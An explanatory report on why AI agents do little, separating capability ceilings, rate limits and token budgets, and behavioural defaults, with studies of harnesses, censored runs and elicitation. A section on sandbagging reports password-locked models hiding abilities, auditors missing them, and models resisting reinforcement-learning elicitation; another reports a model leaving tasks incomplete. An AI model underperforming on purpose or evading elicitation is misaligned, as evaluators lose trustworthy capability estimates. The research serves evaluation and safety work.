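# Why an AI agent does little: capability ceilings, rate limits and behavioural defaults, and how to tell them apart

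## What counts as inactivity, and three explanations of it

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and handle messages. Researchers study them by placing them in a test environment and logging what they do. Sometimes the log is nearly empty because an agent with a full set of tools and a whole simulated day to work in finishes only six tasks, or reads a few files and stops.

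An agent may do little because it is unable to do more, because something outside the model, such as a cap on how often it may act, holds it back, or because it tends not to act even when it is able and free to. All three can produce the same activity count, but they call for different remedies (a better model, a higher cap or a different instruction) and lead to different forecasts. For example, an agent used somewhere without the cap will probably do more if the cap was holding it back, but will still do little if it lacks the skill.

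### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness, the software around it, calls the model, gives it tools, carries out its actions and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without requesting a tool, and control then returns to the user.

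Codex keeps these requests stateless, which means each one carries the conversation so far instead of relying on the server to store it. The model does not run between calls, so it cannot start a task at a given time unless the harness calls it then. Any reply without a tool call ends the loop, even if the work is unfinished and the model has only written a progress report.

The useful unit for counting is the turn, meaning one call to the model and the action that follows. Bolin uses the word for the whole exchange between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can contain hundreds of tool calls, so turn counts from different sources may not be comparable. The developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of four turns in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. The agent first runs the tests and sees three failures, then reads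 two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, and finally reports that all three pass. A cap of two turns would have ended the run before the edit, and the log would contain only a test run and two file reads.

### Seven situations behind a low count

An agent may finish few tasks for at least seven reasons: the harness never called the model; the harness called the model, but the model chose to do nothing; the agent was busy but produced nothing; it stopped early; it was waiting for an answer; it refused; or a limit cut it off.

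Whether an agent looks inactive depends on what one counts. Activity is anything the agent does that the log records, including reading and repeating itself. Production is activity that leaves a result, such as a written file, a completed task or a changed state. An agent can be very active and produce little. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten language models into simulated public-service offices, each a folder of records with decisions pending, and collected 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Agents explored the files in 84.1% of all turns, and in 27.3% of all turns they re-read something they had already read. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced a file or a task of their own choosing in 18.7%. This measure of production is generous, since an empty file counts as much as a useful report. The models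 were small or are now dated, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

Turn counts can be badly misleading as a measure of activity. In two runs from the same experiment, under the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 read every file once, stated that its understanding was complete and ended the run at turn 9, while Mistral-Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and wrote no file. By turn count, the Mistral run was more than five times as active. A production rate alone does not separate stopping early from staying busy without producing anything, so Kozachek and Srivastava also sort runs by how they end.

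An agent's silence is even harder to interpret from outside. OpenClaw, an assistant agent that reaches its user through messaging apps, has no user message to respond to for much of the day, so its harness calls the model on a schedule, by default every 30 minutes, or up to 48 times a day. The harness skips a call outside the user's active hours, when the agent's checklist file exists but is empty, or when no task on the list is due. If the user sets the same start and end time for the active hours, the agent never runs on schedule. When the harness does call, the default prompt tells the model to send a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention, and the harness drops that reply. The user of a silent agent therefore cannot tell whether the model ran 48 times and found nothing worth doing each time, or never ran. Rate limits at the model's provider can have a similar effect, because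 the provider rejects the request with an error and the model produces no reply.

A model can also return nothing for reasons mostly unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a reference page for developers, describes replies that are empty except for two or three tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and are labelled as finishing normally. One common cause is a harness that adds a line of text after each tool result. The user then seems to speak after every result, and the model follows this pattern by ending its reply, which looks like a loss of interest in a log.

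Waiting is common in real use. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analysed one day of traffic from a deployed coding agent, a total of 35,037 sessions. The median session was executing for only 20% of its lifetime. Sessions paused for a person's approval, another agent's result or a follow-up instruction, mostly for one to ten minutes but sometimes overnight. Chang and colleagues argue that software that tracks only "running" and "finished" needs a third state, "waiting". People who read activity logs need the same distinction. Test environments can make waiting harder to identify by giving agents no way to ask for input. The agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's offices had no action for addressing a user, and in 32.4% of the open-ended runs the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. Some of those agents might have asked for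 one if they could, but the harness could record their runs only as inaction.

Refusals leave a clearer trace, though not always. Anthropic labels every successful reply with the reason it ended. One possible label, "refusal", comes from its safety classifiers (filters that screen for prohibited content). Anthropic says a developer can usually get an answer by retrying the request on another Claude model. A model can also decline in ordinary prose, but that reply would presumably be labelled as a normal finish, so someone would have to read the text to find the refusal.

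The remaining runs are those that a limit cuts off. Statisticians call such observations censored, because what the agent would have done next is unknown. Evaluation software still tends to score them. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, a run that hits a limit exits early and is scored "nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to the institute's *Setting Limits*. Anyone who looks only at the scores will then mistake the effect of the limit for a lack of skill.

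### Three explanations

The seven situations describe what happened. To say why it happened, it helps to ask what would have changed the outcome.

A capability ceiling is the most an agent can achieve when it tries and has suitable tools and enough resources. It explains low output if looser limits and clearer instructions barely help and only more ability raises it.

An imposed limit is a restriction from outside the model on how often or how long it may act, or on what it may use. A rate limit, for example, caps actions per unit of time. If an imposed limit is causing the inactivity, the same model with the same prompt does more as soon as someone lifts the limit.

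A behavioural default is what an agent tends to do when it can act, is permitted to, and nothing tells it whether to act. If a default explains the inactivity, changing the agent's instructions or training makes it produce more, even though its ability and limits stay the same.

These definitions settle some cases that are unclear in ordinary speech. An agent without an email tool "cannot" send email, but giving it the tool fixes the problem, so this is an imposed limit rather than a capability ceiling. The empty replies that Anthropic describes originate in the harness, but the harness doesn't restrict the model. Cleaner input fixes them, so they count as behavioural defaults.

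The effect of training is harder to interpret than the effect of a prompt, because training can add ability and change tendencies at the same time. If a one-line prompt gets the agent working, it evidently already had the ability, but if that takes weeks of further training, we can't tell from the result alone whether its ability or its tendencies changed.

The same situation can have different explanations. An agent that waits for approval is under an imposed limit if the harness requires the approval, but is following a default if it asks for permission that nobody required. An agent that reads the same file for the tenth time may be unable to work out the next step, or it may have no instruction to write anything down.

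### Splitting the count into factors

A little arithmetic makes the explanations easier to compare. The number of results an agent delivers in a day is

$$R = N \times a \times s$$

where $N$ is the number of opportunities to act, $a$ is the share of opportunities on which the agent attempts a task, and $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed. This holds by definition for any log that contains the three counts. Imposed limits act mainly on $N$, defaults mainly on $a$ and ceilings mainly on $s$.

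The table shows three invented agents that each finish 6 tasks a day. The last three columns give each agent's daily total when one factor changes and the other two stay fixed.

| Agent | $N$ | $a$ | $s$ | Tasks a day | If $N$ becomes 200 | If $a$ becomes 0.75 | If $s$ becomes 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 96 |
| B | 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 6 | 120 | 6 | 6 |
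| C | 200 | 0.0375 | 0.80 | 6 | 6 | 120 | 6 |

Agent A makes 120 attempts a day and fails at 114 of them. A more insistent prompt barely helps it. Agent B is good at its work but is capped at ten opportunities, so raising the cap to 200 increases its completed tasks from 6 to 120, if enough tasks are available. Agent C has as many opportunities as A and as much skill as B, but passes up more than 96% of its opportunities. A prompt that gets it to attempt 75% of them also raises its completed tasks to 120.

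B and C both average 7.5 attempts a day and succeed at 6 of them. They look the same in a log that lists only attempts and results, even though one needs a higher cap and the other a different prompt. They differ in how often the harness called the model and no attempt followed, and a harness like OpenClaw's hides those calls from the user.

Because the formula is a product, doubling any one factor doubles the output of any of the three agents. A would also reach 120 tasks if it had 4,000 opportunities a day. The formula alone therefore can't identify the cause of low output, and we also have to consider how far each factor could rise. A's share of attempts can rise by at most two thirds, to 1, while its success rate could rise twentyfold. Opportunities have no natural maximum, so to call B limited, we have to say how many it would get without the cap. The example assumes 200.

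Which explanation seems to fit also depends on what counts as an attempt. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, if reading the records counts, the agents nearly always attempted the work and succeeded in roughly a fifth of cases, which looks like A. If only writing something counts, they attempted it in about a fifth of runs, which looks more like C. Because the same behaviour can fit either explanation, an evaluator should choose the definition before looking at the results.

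The explanations also don't always match the factors one to one. A cap of two turns per task leaves $N$ unchanged but makes nearly every attempt fail, so an imposed limit shows up as a low $s$. The factors influence one another, too.

An agent that expects to fail may not try. *Lost in Context*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, reports that models often have the skills for a long task but give up too early because they misjudge how much time and effort it will take. The paper calls this context anxiety. If this explanation is right, some apparent capability ceilings are behavioural defaults, caused by the model misjudging its own ability.

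An agent that expects a limit to cut it off may stop before the limit arrives. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, saw this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. When the model judged that it was near the end of its context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once), it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition used forceful prompts to override the habit. Anthropic suggests that developers whose harness frees up context automatically tell the model this in the prompt and ask it not to stop early. A researcher who raises a cap without telling the agent may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the cap never mattered.

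Agent C's forecast of 120 tasks a day has a similar weakness. Its success rate of 0.80 comes from the few tasks it chose to attempt, which may have been the easy ones. If a new prompt raises its attempts from 7.5 to 150 a day, and it succeeds at only one in five of the additional tasks, it finishes 34.5 tasks a day. That is almost six times as many as before, so the default was limiting its output, but limited ability would now explain most of the 85.5-task shortfall from the forecast.

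## Capability ceilings

An agent has hit its capability ceiling if it could not have done more. A log records only what the agent did, so to tell whether low output reflects a ceiling, we need to know what "could" means for a language model and how to test whether the agent could have done more.

### What it means to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They define the model as only its architecture and trained parameters, so the prompt and the surrounding software count as conditions. A tester can therefore vary most of an agent's harness in search of a better result.

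One definition counts a model as trying to do a task when that aim best explains its output, which avoids assuming that models have intentions. One check is to change the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces "+". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets the original sum right but fails this check.

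The evaluator then discards the responses that weren't attempts and measures how often the rest succeed under the best conditions found. This is the success rate $s$ in the formula above. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the result becomes less reliable with fewer attempts, and an inactive agent makes few.

The definition seems to give the wrong answer for an agent that would succeed if it tried but that nobody can get to try. Harding and Sharadin's example is a model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt gets it to attempt any. Perhaps the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. They suggest that the definition could also require some action that the model has a real chance of producing and that would lead to success if the model tried it. Under the amended definition, a model that never tries would lack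 the capability.

The original definition is more useful for explaining inactivity. The amended one groups a perfectly reluctant agent with an incompetent one, even though a little retraining might get the reluctant agent working and would not help the incompetent one. The amended definition does suit the narrower question of what someone who can only write prompts will get out of an agent, since that person gets nothing from either kind.

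### What successes and failures prove

An agent is capable of a task if it has completed it even once by actually doing the work, but a failure shows only that the prompt, tools and number of attempts it was given weren't enough.

A success is evidence of a capability only if it didn't come from luck, a memorised answer or a shortcut. Guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but is very unlikely to produce a working program of several hundred lines. Memorised answers and shortcuts are a bigger problem. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. It did so largely with simple rules, such as checking whether the statements shared words, and its performance dropped on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. The definition also requires reliability, which a single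 success doesn't establish, so the evaluator still has to repeat the task with variations.

Failures are weaker evidence. Suppose an agent fails a task 30 times in a row under one prompt. If the attempts are independent, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under that prompt is below about 10%, but its success rate under a different prompt could still be anything.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there might always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

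Sometimes the grading is at fault. Harding and Sharadin mention a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between two updates because the newer version formatted its code slightly differently and the grading method couldn't handle the change.

A capability ceiling is always an estimate. Evaluators estimate it by improving the prompt and tools, allowing more attempts and training the model until the results stop improving. Results often rise with the budget too, so the estimate also depends on imposed limits. A plateau is much better evidence of a ceiling than one low score, although it may only mean that a particular method no longer improves results.

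### When inability looks like inactivity

A lack of skill can look like inactivity rather than failed attempts. An agent with dozens of tools may never find the one it needs and stop after reading a few files. Or it may find the tool but call it incorrectly. If the model writes its command in a form that a harness like Codex's doesn't recognise, the harness may treat the reply as a final message, and the log will show an agent that quit after one turn.

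On longer tasks, an agent may lose track of its progress and reread files. It may also be unable to form a plan, and might then summarise what it has read and stop.

An evaluator can test for these problems by supplying whatever seems to be missing: the name of the tool, a more forgiving parser, a running note of progress or a list of steps. The list of steps is the hardest to interpret, because it also tells the agent to act. An agent that starts working after receiving one may have needed the plan or only the instruction to act. To find out which, the evaluator can run the same agent with only an instruction to finish the task. If that works equally well, planning wasn't the problem.

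### Testing execution alone

A model may fail at a task even when it has a complete plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge for a task, so that they could fail only in carrying it out. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was a series of these words, given one per turn. At every turn the model looked up the word's number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

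Some arithmetic shows why such an easy task can still go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting through $t$ steps without error is $p^t$. That chance falls to 50% at a length of

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Two agents that look almost identical on a short test can therefore differ tenfold in the length of task they can finish.

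Sinha and colleagues found that models did considerably worse than their accuracy on the first step would suggest. They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

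This happened partly because accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, which makes further errors more likely when the history already contains many.

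Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was clean, but still got worse as errors accumulated. "Thinking", in which the model reasons at length before each answer, did help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed accurate even when every previous answer was wrong. The conference abstract of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* makes the slightly weaker claim that thinking models "self-condition less".

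Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could manage in one turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. GPT-5, using reasoning, reached 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, also with reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap, but Sinha and colleagues also saw a large improvement when they let the weaker models reason step by step. An evaluator who had tested those models only with direct answers would have mistaken the effect of a setting for a limit on their capability.

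The models date from 2025, and keeping a running total is far simpler than real agent work. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The experiment does show that an agent can know exactly what to do and still complete very little. It is weaker evidence about agents that stop responding, because these models answered at every turn, even as their answers became less accurate.

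### Elicitation by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples, and it can bring out abilities that no known prompt does. To judge how well it works, a researcher needs a model whose true ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models by training each one to do well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password gave them the true ceiling, which they then tried to reach without the password by fine-tuning.

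When they fine-tuned on good demonstrations, a single one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each one contains less information. One demonstration is far too little to teach a model to program, so a large improvement after a single example is good evidence that the ability was already there. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much training it takes.

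The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the fine-tuned models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their true ceiling, however many examples they received. An evaluator without the password would have seen the results level off and wrongly concluded that the model could do no better. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, which they think weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the test.

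Reinforcement learning is an option when nobody can supply demonstrations but someone can recognise a good answer. The model produces many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. In one version, the researchers collected 640 answers per round, trained on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining bugs. It worked much less well in maths when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at maths, because there were too few correct answers to reward.

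That failure matters a lot for inactive agents, because an agent that never attempts a task gives reinforcement learning nothing to reward, however capable it is. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues first trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt. Their results therefore apply most directly to agents that try and do badly, and less certainly to agents that don't try.

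Artificially hidden abilities may also be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. In a small-scale experiment, models trained with the password lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models given it later.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its scores might then stay low however much the prompts improved, just as they would at a real ceiling. Sandbagging doesn't fit neatly into the three explanations. The model has the ability, so this isn't a ceiling, but it holds back even when told to do the task, so this isn't quite a behavioural default either.

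*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, tested how well auditors can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless a password was present. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which ones by reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

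The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two out of five right. Training on one correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This ambiguity matters much less to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a score is a ceiling. If one demonstration raises a model's score substantially, the original score wasn't its ceiling, whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove possible sandbagging rather than to detect it. The training examples have to come from the test on which the model may be sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on tasks it already did honestly had little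 effect on the tasks it was sandbagging, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found much the same.

The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten models (including a practice round) and one team of auditors. The tests had clear correct answers, unlike much of what agents do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it could be harder to draw full performance from a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than from one with a password lock, but they think current models would probably not get past basic monitoring. When an agent does little in an ordinary test, a missing tool or a poor prompt is a much more likely explanation than sandbagging.

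Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help distinguish a capability ceiling from deliberate underperformance. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open models to give wrong answers and compared their internal activity with that of the same models answering honestly. They grouped attention heads, the components that move information between different parts of a text, by how closely their activity was related. When the models were told to underperform, connections within these groups became sparser in all four. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered some of the suppressed accuracy, by an amount that varied between models, and lowered accuracy on honest answering by at most 1.25 percentage points.

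Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads helped less on average, which suggests the method had found something specific to underperformance. But to choose the heads, Niyigaba and colleagues needed a record of the same model answering honestly. An auditor who suspects sandbagging usually has no such record, or at least can't be sure which answers were honest.

Training on correct demonstrations is still the best-supported way to recover a hidden ability, but it requires a person or model that can produce them. When neither human experts nor other available models can do a task, the main alternative is reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that models trained to underperform selectively could resist it. A low score on such a task is therefore only weak evidence of a ceiling, even if repeated attempts at elicitation have not raised it.

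## Rate limits, budgets and other imposed limits

A low score can also mean that the agent ran out of turns, tokens or time. Most harnesses restrict their agents in several ways at once, usually to control costs or end stuck runs.

### How the limits work

A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, in which the "tokens" are permits and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models read. The bucket holds up to $b$ permits and gains new ones at a steady rate of $r$ per second until it is full. Each call uses one permit, and a call that arrives when the bucket is empty has to wait or fails. Starting with a full bucket, an agent can make at most

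$$N(t) = b + rt$$

calls in $t$ seconds.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 permits and gains one every six seconds, and the agent tries to make a call every two seconds. Its first 14 calls go through without delay over 26 seconds. By then the bucket is almost empty, so the agent soon slows to one call every six seconds. In an hour it makes at most 610 calls instead of about 1,800. The same limit doesn't affect an agent that takes ten seconds to choose each action. A 20-second test wouldn't reveal the limit for either agent.

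Other caps restrict the length of a run. Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can cap clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost. A message cap counts tool results as well as the model's replies. If the standing instructions and the task take one message each, a cap of 30 messages leaves room for 14 turns with one tool call each, or 7 turns with three. An agent that makes three calls at a time gets 21 calls instead of 14, but looks half as active if activity is measured in turns.

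Token caps can also mislead. By default, Inspect counts every token the model reads or writes, and a harness that resends the whole conversation on every turn uses up the budget faster and faster. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, $n$ turns use about

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1{,}000\,n(n+1)$$

tokens. A budget of 500,000 runs out during turn 22 and a budget of 1 million during turn 32, so doubling the budget adds only ten turns. An evaluator who doubles a token cap and sees little change may not have loosened the limit by much.

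Waiting uses up some budgets but not others. Inspect's working-time cap doesn't count time spent waiting for a rate limit, a person's approval or the answer to a question. A clock-time cap counts all of it, so a 10-minute wait for approval uses two thirds of a 15-minute cap.

The context window is another limit, and Anthropic says agents in real use often exhaust it. The harness then has to end the run or make room, for example by deleting old tool results or replacing earlier turns with a summary (compaction). Making room lets the run continue, but the agent may lose information it needs.

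A bigger budget doesn't help with every limit. A schedule determines whether the harness calls the agent at all, as with OpenClaw's half-hourly calls. An agent that lacks a tool or permission can't take the actions that require it, however many turns remain. Sometimes this limit applies only in certain situations, as when a simulated world makes a tool available in only one location.

### Runs that a limit cuts off

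Because Inspect nearly always scores a censored run as a failure, a limit can lower the reported success rate. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a cap of 50 turns. It solves 40, gives up or submits a wrong answer on 30, and is still working on the other 30 when it reaches the cap. The reported success rate is 40%. With more turns the agent would have solved between 40 and 70 tasks, but a reader can't tell from the scores where in that range the number would fall.

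Leaving out the censored runs gives a success rate of 40 out of 70, or 57%, but this is also biased, because the tasks that take longest are often the hardest. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped models partway through their reasoning on exam questions and made them answer. Overall accuracy rose as they allowed more reasoning, but accuracy among the unfinished runs did not rise steadily, because each stopping point left a smaller, different set of questions. After 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-14B was still reasoning in only 18.7% of its runs on graduate-level science questions.

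Using logs to predict how censored runs would have ended seems to be hard, at least for language models. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a test with 100 coding runs that had reached a token limit, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Six models received a summary of each run, including the files changed and the tests run, and decided whether to let it continue. They chose correctly in 49% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing.

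Rerunning the tasks with a higher cap is more reliable. One set of long runs also gives the success rate at every shorter cap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, then plots the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. Reading the success rate for a shorter cap off this curve assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under that cap, which may be false if the harness tells the agent its budget.

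Evaluators sometimes keep a cap they know is too low. AISI caps runs at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. AISI says the cap artificially lowers success rates, but that without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The capped results are useful for comparing models, but they understate what each model can do.

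### Signs of a limit in the log

The clearest sign of a cap on run length is many runs ending at exactly the same point. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models in a warehouse simulation, and all five averaged exactly 12 turns because the simulation lasts 12 turns. On software tasks with a cap of 160 turns, the highest average among the same models was 63, so at most two fifths of that model's runs can have reached the cap.

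A cap can reduce how much an agent does even when its average use is below the cap. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a web-search agent limited to ten searches per question used 7.87 on average. With a limit of 30, it averaged 13.77, so the lower limit must have cut many of its searches short. The whole distribution of run lengths is a better guide than the average.

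Rate limits and schedules show up in the timing of calls instead. In the token-bucket example, a burst of calls is followed by calls exactly six seconds apart. An agent that runs on a schedule also acts at regular intervals, so regular spacing suggests that something outside the model sets the pace but doesn't show what. Rejected calls are stronger evidence of a rate limit, but some client software retries them automatically, and the log may then show only one slow call.

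Inspect records clock time and working time separately, and a large gap between them means the run spent a long time waiting. But for some model providers, Inspect can't separate retries from successful requests and counts both as working time.

A missing tool may leave an error message if the agent tries to use it. If the agent never tries, the log looks the same as if the tool had been available but unused. The recorded reason a run ended can also help, but an agent that stops early because it predicts it will run out of budget may be logged as having finished normally.

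### Experiments with larger budgets

Until recently, extra budget often made little difference, because agents lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this has changed in computer security. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran agents on private sets of hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra budget than older ones. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the agents couldn't solve those tasks.

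Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs more than the last. Even so, the average run under AISI's 50-million-token cap cost only about $10. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, cost per success falls, then rises once the extra turns mostly prolong runs that would fail anyway. Someone paying for results can sensibly stop at the budget where it is lowest, but the agent may still be able to solve more tasks with a larger one. AISI cautions that the samples were too small for precise success rates.

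McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to other work. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The harness summarised older turns when the conversation became too long, and agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table compares success rates at the largest budget typical of published evaluations with those at the end of the longer runs.

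| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
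| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because they were measured from a typical budget that was already large. AISI reports that performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25% over the wider range from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is much less certain than it appears in the table, because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

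The number of answers an agent may submit is another imposed limit, and many evaluations allow only one. Allowing more raised success on all five benchmarks, including by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the harness showed agents whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. These figures are generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers is right. In practice, an agent that doesn't know it has the right answer may replace it with a wrong one.

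If results stop improving as the budget grows, the agent may have reached its capability ceiling. It may instead have hit a turn cap or a timeout, or have little of the test left to complete. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, results levelled off for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen and colleagues think the older model could get no further, whereas the newer one was already completing most of the steps.

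A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. McFadyen and colleagues' harness encouraged this by prompting agents after each answer to refine it or try a different approach. The gains therefore came from the higher cap and these prompts together, and the higher cap alone might have produced much smaller gains.

The search experiment by Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google, comes closer to testing the cap alone. Their agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in a simple harness, had separate caps on searches and page visits. Raising both caps from 10 to 30 nearly doubled the number of searches, but raising them further to 100 increased the average number of searches only to 14.24. The agent usually stopped because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck. At a cap of 100, a default or a lack of skill must explain why it stopped on most questions.

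Accuracy still rose from 10.5% to 12.6% when the cap was raised from 30 to 100. Very long searches may have helped with a few questions, but accuracy also varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs at the higher cap, so part of the increase could be chance.

Changing the harness helped much more. Liu and colleagues had it respond to each proposed answer with a message telling the agent to keep exploring because budget remained, which improved accuracy up to a point. They also built a more elaborate harness that planned the search, checked each answer and used any remaining budget for new attempts. The same model reached 24.6% with this harness under the same cap of 100, so the cap can't have been the main reason the simpler agent scored only 12.6%.

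### When the agent expects to run out

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a fix for the model's tendency to wrap up early. The company turned on a version of the model with a context window of 1 million tokens but still limited use to 200,000. The usable context stayed the same, but the model stopped cutting its work short, apparently because it no longer predicted that it would run out.

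Wrapping up early is therefore a behavioural default under the definitions used here, even though it looks like the effect of a limit. It depended on the model's estimate of its remaining tokens, which Cognition found was consistently too low. These are a company's observations about its own product, without counts, so they show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

Anthropic had the same problem with the model and found that compaction alone didn't solve it. Its engineers added context resets, which start a fresh conversation and hand over notes on the work so far. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the habit had disappeared when they later used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the resets as "just overhead" from then on. A workaround for one model's defaults can therefore restrict the next model needlessly.

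Many models seem to make the opposite mistake and carry on too long. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments. They showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked it either to estimate how much more budget it needed or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

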